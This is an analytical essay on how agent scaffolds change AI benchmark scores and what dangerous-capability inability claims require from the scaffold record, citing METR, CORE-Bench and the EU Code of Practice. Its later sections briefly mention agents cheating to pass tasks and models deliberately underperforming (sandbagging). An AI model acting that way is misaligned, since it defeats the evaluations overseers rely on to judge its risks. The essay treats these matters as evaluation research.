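The first premise depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company deciding which coding agent to buy would reject it, because the developer's engineering is part of what it pays for. The second is sound, since the same model's scores can differ by several points even between established scaffolds. The third is too strong. An evaluator can keep using an old release as long as the developer's servers accept it and new models run in it. Some new models don't, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which needed a newer version of Claude Code than its predecessors did.

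The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a scaffold can treat all models identically and still suit some better than others. In the notation used earlier for two models and two scaffolds, locking gives

B(M₂, S) − B(M₁, S) = [a(M₂) − a(M₁)] + [c(M₂, S) − c(M₁, S)].

The scaffold's general effect, b(S), cancels out, but the effects specific to each pair of model and scaffold remain. If the scaffold happens to suit M₁ better than M₂, the comparison understates M₂.

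Ye and colleagues modeled their scaffold partly on Claude Code, so they checked whether it favors Claude models. They point out that other models lead on some measures, but this is weak evidence against favoritism because a model can lead even if the scaffold puts it at a disadvantage. They also counted how often the tool definitions rejected each model's calls. Three models from other developers had lower rejection rates than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the definitions don't seem to be fitted to Claude.

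Judging by the same figures, however, the definitions seem to suit some models better than others. The six models with the fewest rejections had rates of 1.1 to 2.1 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for all 14. If every model made the same number of calls, the other eight, which include GPT-5.4, would average about 4.7 percent. A model may still complete the task after a rejected call, since it may be able to try again.

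Zhu and colleagues accept that no shared scaffold is neutral, and they defend locking the scaffold only for comparisons within that stated scaffold. They also advise against using a product as the shared scaffold, because another company's model might do badly there just because it isn't compatible. The lack of a neutral scaffold doesn't undermine this narrower argument, but most readers want to know which model is better in general. How much they can learn about that from a locked scaffold depends on the size of the pair effects.

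### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

If a developer's product suits its own models much better than a general scaffold does, switching to the product should raise the score. METR tested this in February 2026 by comparing time horizons measured in Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5 with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before each action, several copies of the model propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

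Neither Claude Code nor Codex had a significant advantage over the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the time horizons, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent.

METR considered whether the products had run out of tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5's results were still improving near the limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the preliminary result barely changed.

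METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that may work better in Codex. METR doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could matter. The products are also built for users who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present.

METR's result is also weaker evidence for locking than it appears, because METR did not use the same general scaffold for both models. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. This means METR compared each product with the general scaffold that seemed to suit its model, and locking either scaffold for both models would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

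Newer data show larger gaps for some models. The business software company Ramp ran 13 models in their developers' scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, a blog post, reanalyzed the results. These are the solve rates for four of the models:

| Model | Developer's scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
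| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |

GPT-6.1 Terra beats Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each runs in its developer's scaffold, but trails by 10.6 points when both run in the generic scaffold. micjm suggests that stronger models lose less in a generic scaffold, but the trend is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051) and explains about 30 percent of the variation.

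How many points a model loses in a command-line scaffold may depend more on its developer than on its strength. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same score on the intelligence index that micjm used, yet Muse Wonder lost only 0.8 points. CAIS found a similar pattern with a different command-line scaffold. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions scored 4 to 15 points lower in that scaffold than in Codex, while two Claude models scored about as high as Anthropic had reported, or higher. A locked scaffold that offers only a command line may therefore put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

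### Models that depend on their training scaffold

Training may cause some of these differences. Developers often fine-tune a model on records of successful agent runs, and much of the public data of this kind comes from OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four fine-tuned models in four scaffolds, along with the two models they were made from. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

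| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B (original of the first three) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (original of Nebius) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |

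Each of the four fine-tuned models comes first, or ties for first, in at least one scaffold. An evaluator who used only one scaffold could have named any of them the best, depending on the scaffold chosen.

The Nebius model, trained on OpenHands records, scored 29 points lower in mini-swe-agent. SWE-Lego dropped 44 points in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the differences between scaffolds to fine-tuning, because the original models' scores varied less. But the original Qwen3-32B lost a larger share of its score than the Nebius model did, falling from 29.0 to 8.0 percent.

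A better test is how much fine-tuning helped in each scaffold. The Nebius model beat the model it was fine-tuned from by 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. The gain in mini-swe-agent was about a quarter of the gain in OpenHands, which supports their conclusion. Both OpenHands scores come from earlier reports, so differences in settings may account for some of this gap.

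Their own training experiment had a similar result. Fine-tuning a model on 576 successful runs in Claude Code raised its score by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Most of the improvement did not carry over to the unfamiliar scaffolds, though they emphasize the part that did.

Training in a single scaffold doesn't always have this effect. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares two ways of training a 30-billion-parameter model, each using one scaffold. After supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate recorded runs, the model produced a valid submission in 17.7 percent of attempts in an unfamiliar scaffold. After training with the paper's own method, it did so in 83.9 percent.

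Training a model in many scaffolds doesn't remove the score differences either. DeepSeek trained its model in several versions of Claude Code, in OpenCode and in its own scaffold, among others, but the model's scores on DeepSWE v1.1 still differed by up to 8.7 points between scaffolds. Its two best scores came from scaffolds with only a command line, so a bare locked scaffold is not a handicap for every model.

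Thangarajah and colleagues recommend reporting at least one score from a scaffold the model wasn't trained on. This is easy for open models with published training data, but outsiders usually don't know which scaffolds a company used to train a closed model.

### How well scaffolds agree on rankings

An October 2026 study, *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimates how far a ranking of models would survive a change of scaffold. Its inter-scaffold reliability is the expected correlation between models' results in two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same n tasks:

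ρ = (V_M + V_MT/n) / (V_M + V_MT/n + V_MS + V_e/n).

Here

- V_M is the variance from lasting differences between models;
- V_MT is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than on others;
- V_MS is the variance from the fit between particular models and scaffolds;
- V_e is the remaining variance, including chance.

The first two affect both scaffolds' results alike, so they appear in both the numerator and the denominator. A scaffold's general effect appears in neither, since adding the same amount to every model's result doesn't change how the models rank. With many tasks, the terms divided by n become negligible. If V_M is then three times V_MS, the coefficient is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

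The estimates run from 0.151 (95 percent interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. Both intervals are wide. The data for Online Mind2Web cover 13 models, of which 10 ran in both available scaffolds, so all its evidence about the fit between models and scaffolds comes from one pair of scaffolds. CORE-Bench Hard has 34 models and three scaffolds. The two intervals don't overlap, so rankings are probably more stable on CORE-Bench Hard, but neither benchmark has enough scaffolds to represent all those in use.

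Like the variance shares calculated earlier, the coefficient depends on the choice of models, so evaluators should recalculate it when new models arrive.

Adding tasks does little to solve the problem. The study also estimates the reliability of each benchmark's model ranking with the scaffolds it already has. Unlimited similar tasks would raise this figure by at most 0.097, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. With unlimited tasks and k scaffolds, the most it can reach is

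V_M / (V_M + V_MS/k).

If V_M and V_MS are equal, the reliability of a model ranking is at most 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.75 with three and 0.83 with five. An evaluator who wants a general ranking of models would often do better to run fewer tasks in more scaffolds. Rankings of complete agents don't have this problem, because the scaffold is part of what is being compared. The reliability of those rankings was 0.935 or higher on all nine benchmarks.

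### When a locked scaffold ages

An evaluator who locks a scaffold for years can compare new models with old ones without needing bridging runs. But if newer models depend on features that the locked scaffold lacks, their scores will increasingly understate what they can do in current scaffolds. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent in both the locked scaffold and a current one, while a new model scores 60 percent in the locked scaffold and 68 percent in the current one. The measured improvement is 10 points in the locked scaffold and 18 in the current one.

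So far there is little direct evidence of such aging. Liu and Han found no clear loss when they ran Opus 5 in a year-old Claude Code. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares four Claude Code releases, from 2.1.105 to 2.1.259, and their scores differ by at most 1.4 points. However, DeepSeek had trained the model in several versions of Claude Code, so other models may be more sensitive. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, but with GPT-5 it still did at least as well as Codex.

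Fixed limits may become outdated sooner than prompts or tools. A token budget that was more than enough for an older model can cut off a newer one that works on a problem for longer. Evaluators can check for this by repeating some runs with a much larger budget, as METR did.

Evaluators can also test each new model in both the locked scaffold and an up-to-date one, and publish both scores. If the gap between the scores keeps growing with each generation of models, that would suggest the locked scaffold is becoming outdated. A gap that appears only with one developer's models more likely means that the locked scaffold suits those models poorly.

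Replacing an aged scaffold usually means starting a new series of scores. Zhu and colleagues would link the old and new series only if bridging runs show that scores shift by about the same amount for all models and their ranking stays stable. Replacing an aged scaffold fails this test almost by definition, because the new scaffold helps newer models more than older ones. The evaluator should then publish the two series separately, with bridging results for both old and new models.

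## What an elicitation claim needs from the scaffold record

A ranking of models shows which one did better under stated conditions. Safety tests check whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing at all, and a company may release the model or hold it back depending on the result. A negative result is only as reliable as the elicitation claim behind it, which is the claim that the testers drew out enough of the model's ability for a low score to be evidence that the model lacks the capability.

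### "Can" and "cannot"

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of server. "The model can do it" is true if the model succeeds in at least one scaffold. "The model cannot do it" is true only if the model would fail in every scaffold that the relevant users could get or build. Let τ be the score that would count as having the ability, and R the set of scaffolds within those users' reach. Then

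- "can" means that B(M, S) ≥ τ for at least one S in R;
- "cannot" means that B(M, S) < τ for every S in R.

If completing a task even once would be dangerous, one recorded success in one identified scaffold proves that the model has a dangerous capability. The record should include the manifest, the complete log and the number of attempts. Readers need the log because an agent can also pass by cheating, or because the scaffold performed the difficult step. METR, for example, estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting the runs in which the agent cheated as successes would have raised the estimate to 3 hours and 50 minutes.

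A recorded success remains true when someone publishes a better scaffold, but a claim of inability can become false even if the model hasn't changed, because the new scaffold adds to R. R also includes scaffolds that nobody has written yet, which no record can list. The testers have results from one or a few scaffolds and need an argument that covers the rest.

### Four premises of an inability claim

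The argument has four premises:

- Score: in scaffold S, the model scored below the threshold.
- Effort: S was about as good as what the relevant users could build within a stated budget and time.
- Margin: any remaining elicitation gap is smaller than a stated number of points, m.
- Deployment: the scaffold in which the model reaches its users adds no ability that S lacked.

If U is the upper confidence limit of the measured score, the claim holds as long as U + m < τ.

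METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a claim of this kind. METR concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely, within six months, to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive and spread on their own. An aggressive projection put the time horizon at 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR considered anything under 20 hours too short for these dangers. OpenAI reviewed and approved the text before METR published it.

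A good record proves that a particular agent got a particular result, and lets others with access repeat the test. It should also give the number of attempts per task. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by several governments' AI institutes, testers gave two open models ten attempts at each cybersecurity task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Ten failures in a row are weaker evidence of inability than they seem. An agent with a success rate of p fails ten independent attempts with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which is still 5 percent when p is 26 percent. An agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time will fail all ten attempts more often than not, but an attacker who can run it 50 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one success. The threshold must therefore specify the number of attempts allowed.

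The record can't prove that the model failed for lack of ability, because a manifest wouldn't show whether tasks were broken, the model failed on purpose (sandbagging), or someone had suppressed its abilities. METR read through failed runs and found that some tasks were broken. Without seven problematic tasks, the estimated time horizon rose to 3 hours and 28 minutes. METR found no sign of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning, but described its evidence as weak. It also relied on OpenAI's statement that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.

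To show what the testers tried, the record should list every scaffold version they tested, with its score, and the working hours and money they spent. The failed versions matter as much as the best one, because without them readers can't tell whether a result came from a long search or a first attempt. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls for researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones.

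Elicitation effort can vary widely within one study. Starace notes that for METR's original time horizon paper, researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. A low score for either of those two models is therefore stronger evidence of inability than the same score for any other model in the study.

The scaffold record doesn't show what other people could build, but a simple probability model can help estimate the chance that another team would do better. Suppose several equally skilled teams work independently with the same budget. Each is equally likely to build the best scaffold, so after k teams have finished, the chance that the next one beats them all is 1/(k + 1). That chance is 50 percent after one team and falls to 5 percent only after 19. Few evaluators can afford 19 teams, so an elicitation claim also needs a margin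 for how much better the next team might do.

A record can show whether a larger budget still helps. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. This suggests more tokens would have changed little in the same scaffold, but a different scaffold might have used them better. METR also tried Codex and a simple scaffold that condenses its history automatically. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own scaffold, with Codex's time horizon below one hour, although they did not run on exactly the same tasks.

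Such comparisons can reveal a large gap but can't rule one out, because the best scaffold may be one that nobody tried. The size of the margin is therefore a judgment based on the gaps found in earlier tests.

**The deployment.** The evaluator can compare the manifest of S with that of the released product and look for extra tools, larger budgets or wider permissions. But the evaluator often can't see the developer's internal scaffolds, and neither party knows what other companies will connect to the model later. METR relied on, but did not verify, OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI could have supported the assurance by giving METR the manifests of its internal agents.

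### How large the gaps have been

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and it solved about 33 percent of the tasks. The same model solved 62.2 percent in the best public scaffold known to use it.

The simple scaffold stopped after 50 messages and deleted the oldest ones when the history grew too long. It made only one attempt and had no prompts written for the benchmark. The best public scaffolds typically use more computation and are tailored to the benchmark, for example with separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing tests. An attacker who works on one kind of target for months could also use more computation and tailor a scaffold to it, so the gap between the scaffolds matters for a claim that a model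 can't do something, even though counting it would be unfair in a ranking.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected 54 percent with low elicitation and 87 percent with high. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they expected 55 and 66 percent. They attribute the smaller gap on Cybench to far fewer people having tried to get high scores on it. A small gap between existing scaffolds can therefore mean that elicitation matters little, or that hardly anyone has looked for better scaffolds.

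The developers of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific papers, had planned to open a private set of test papers once an agent passed 80 percent. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did much better in a scaffold based on Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms a score of 78 percent, which rose to 95 percent, above the threshold, after the developers corrected grading errors.

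The table gives the scores of four models before those corrections, in percent.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 | +14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 | +36 |

The exact percentages on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, such as 77.78 percent for Opus 4.5, are consistent with a test of 45 tasks. If there were 45 tasks, Opus 4.5 gained 16, far more than chance would explain. Opus 4.1 lost four, which could easily be chance if each score comes from a single run.

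The CORE-Bench team doesn't know why the gap was so large. The newer models may be tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. An evaluator who had compared the two scaffolds on Opus 4.1 would have kept CORE-Agent and then underestimated Opus 4.5 by 36 points.

The gap also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model's scores in mini-SWE-agent and Live-SWE-agent were only about 1 point apart. The model scored 76.8 percent in mini-SWE-agent, well above the 54 percent that Pimpale and colleagues expected from simple scaffolds by that time.

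Among the newer scaffold swaps described earlier, Starace's study found gaps of up to 28 points, while METR found no significant difference when it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds. The median gap in Koc and colleagues' larger grid was about 8 points.

These figures support a margin of around 10 points only if the testers have tried several good scaffolds with the same model on similar tasks. If they used a single scaffold that nobody has compared with others, 30 to 40 points would be safer. With a threshold of 50 percent, they could then claim inability only if the model solved very few tasks. These margins are rough. The best-known gaps attracted attention because they were large, but every measured gap is a lower bound, because someone may still build a better scaffold.

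### What the rules and standards ask for

The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It applies to signatories that develop the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and developers can comply with the EU AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on August 2, 2026.

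Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and the Code lists scaffolding and tools among the things to adapt. Several of its provisions correspond to the premises above:

- Elicitation must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model (effort).
- It must also match the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access (deployment).
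- The developer's Model Report must justify why the risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins (margin).
- The report must also name foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. These are expiry conditions.

Developers must update the report if they have good reason to think something has seriously undermined the justification. The Code's examples include access to new tools, more computation per task and better evaluation methods. For a company's most capable models, an update is due at least every six months, with some exceptions.

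These provisions require only a description of the scaffold. The Model Report must describe how the developer conducted the evaluations and elicited the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include the system prompt, but as part of describing how the developer wants the model to behave, so that prompt may differ from the one used in the tests. Updated Model Reports must have a version number and a changelog.

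The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, which it defines as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer could hardly demonstrate this without identifying the scaffold's code. One way the Code suggests to demonstrate reproducibility is to give the EU's AI Office the evaluation code, the environment and the elicitation techniques through a secure channel. If the evaluation code includes the agent's code, this would be as useful as a manifest together with the files it lists.

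Another provision lets a developer skip independent external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Developers must allow for measurement error, but the condition doesn't mention scaffolds, so a stronger model could meet it by running in a scaffold that suits it badly. Using the old model's scaffold for both would not rule this out, as Claude Opus 4.6's low score in Live-SWE-agent shows. A safer rule would compare the best score each model reached after similar effort.

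*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Reports have to specify the exact model versions, which the sample text identifies by date and time to the second. They also have to describe the agent scaffold the testers used or how they developed it, with at least a high-level account of the tools. If the scaffold is open source, its name is enough, even though one name can cover many versions. Full credit requires more detail, including token limits, sampling settings and, if possible, example prompts, but it does not require the scaffold's version.

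STREAM covers the logic of the claim better. It asks which results would rule the ability in or out, what evidence would falsify the report's conclusions, and whether the developer wrote these criteria down in advance. It also asks for results under other testing conditions, which help readers judge the margin.

Government guidance concentrates on the search for a better method. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators who refine their method step by step to document what they changed each time, why, and how it affected results, which is close to keeping a changelog. It also says that grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the goal is to find out what each model can do.

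For scaffold design, the network refers readers to other documents, including a draft on benchmark evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on that draft until March 31, 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives more general advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asking evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols.

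| Document | On the scaffold | On the search and the limits of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Description of how the developer elicited the model | Match likely misusers and expected use; name conditions that would end the justification |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Description, or just the name if open source | State what would rule the ability in or out; report other test conditions |
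| UK AISI | Advice on building it well | Set a baseline; report negative results; consider different kinds of attacker |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Refers to other guidance | Record each change, the reason and the effect |

None of these provisions calls for a scaffold's release number, commit or hash, but some ordinary leaderboards already publish release numbers. Snorkel AI lists one next to every result on a coding benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 16.33 percent there at very high reasoning effort and 14.80 percent at medium effort. The first run is listed with Codex 0.153.3 and the second with 0.159.2, so reasoning effort may not be the only cause of the difference.

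Developers' reports have often lacked even a full description. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three were relatively weak on listing elicitation conditions in detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's elicitation rules. It credits Anthropic with adapting the amount of computation in its tests, for example through flexible token limits in cybersecurity evaluations, but readers would need the limits themselves to repeat a test.

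### One claim and what can end it

The following claim, about an invented model and benchmark, contains everything a reader needs to check the premises.

> A team of three experienced engineers with four weeks and $20,000 cannot get Model A (snapshot of September 15, 2026) to solve half of the 200 tasks in NetTasks 1.4, with one attempt per task. The best score was 30 percent, in scaffold K 3.2.0 (manifest 60d3), with an upper confidence limit of 35 percent. Three teams with this budget searched independently, using separate practice tasks, and their final scores were 24, 27 and 30 percent. The margin for better elicitation is 10 points. The claim expires on April 1, 2027, or earlier if the model changes, if its product gains a new tool or a larger budget, or if a public scaffold scores higher than K.

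The upper limit plus the margin is 45 percent, below the threshold of 50. Reporting the best of three scores slightly overstates the model's ability, but this makes an inability claim more conservative. By the formula above, a fourth team would have a 25 percent chance of beating 30 percent. To disprove the claim, it would need a scaffold far better than any the first three built. The three scores were only 6 points apart, so this is unlikely but possible.

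In November, the developer adds a debugger to the product, which lets the model inspect running programs. The deployment premise fails because scaffold K had no such tool. The old score is still correct, but it no longer describes what users have. The evaluator adds the debugger to K, gives the new scaffold its own manifest, and tests again. The model now solves 38 percent, with an upper limit of 44. Adding the margin to that limit gives 54 percent, so the evaluator has to withdraw the claim even though the model still scores well below 50.

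**A better public scaffold.** Suppose someone publishes a scaffold that raises the score from 30 to 34 percent. The effort premise fails, because the relevant users can now download something better than K and spend their four weeks improving it. The margin premise still holds, because the gain is smaller than 10 points. The evaluator can restate the claim with the new scaffold, but the upper limit of 39.5 percent plus the 10-point margin is 49.5 percent, just below the threshold. If the new scaffold had scored 47 percent, the margin premise would also have failed, and the upper limit alone would have exceeded the threshold.

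**A model update.** The developer replaces the snapshot but keeps the name "Model A". The score premise fails because nobody has tested the new model. The effort and margin premises also fail because the search found the best scaffold for the old model. A bridging run in K would give the new model a score, but a new claim of inability would also require the evaluator to try other scaffolds again, as the switch from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench shows. If the record had named only "Model A", readers might not have noticed that the claim had lapsed.

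| Event | Premises that fail | What would renew the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New tool in the product | Deployment | A test with the tool added |
| Slightly better public scaffold | Effort | A test in the new scaffold |
| Much better public scaffold | Effort and margin | Nothing, if the upper limit is now above the threshold |
| Model update | Score, effort and margin | A new search with several scaffolds |

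The fixed date covers changes that the evaluator hasn't noticed. METR similarly limited its conclusion about OpenAI's models to the next six months, with a projection for April 2026, and warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could invalidate it sooner. That period has passed, so the conclusion no longer covers OpenAI's current models.

### Can exact records create false confidence?

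A manifest hash looks equally precise whether the scaffold took a year or an afternoon to build, so readers might mistake careful record-keeping for careful elicitation. A team that has to document every file may also have less time to improve its agent. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations, so a report could earn full credit for accurately describing weak elicitation.

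Pimpale and colleagues avoided this problem by labeling their simple scaffold's results "low-elicitation" and showing the best public scores beside them, even though they had described the scaffold in detail and published its code. A reader who sees both numbers is unlikely to take 33 percent for the limit of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do. Evaluators can do the same by always reporting the search effort and the margin next to the scaffold's identifier.

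A good record also helps others find weak elicitation. The CORE-Bench team named the scaffold when it published Opus 4.5's score of 42 percent, so Carlini could run the same model on the same tasks in another scaffold and show how much the first had understated the model's performance. The team confirmed the results within three days. If it had reported only the model and the score, readers would have had less reason to suspect the scaffold.

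This kind of correction depends on outsiders being able to run the test. Evaluators often keep tests of dangerous abilities private, so even a complete record may go unchallenged. The evaluator could instead give a second team the model, the practice tasks and the first team's scaffold, and pay it to search for ways to beat the score. If time is short, this search should take priority over detailed documentation, because software can collect most of a manifest automatically. A score reported with a hash but no account of the search is still usable as a result for that scaffold, but readers shouldn't accept it as evidence that the model lacks the ability.
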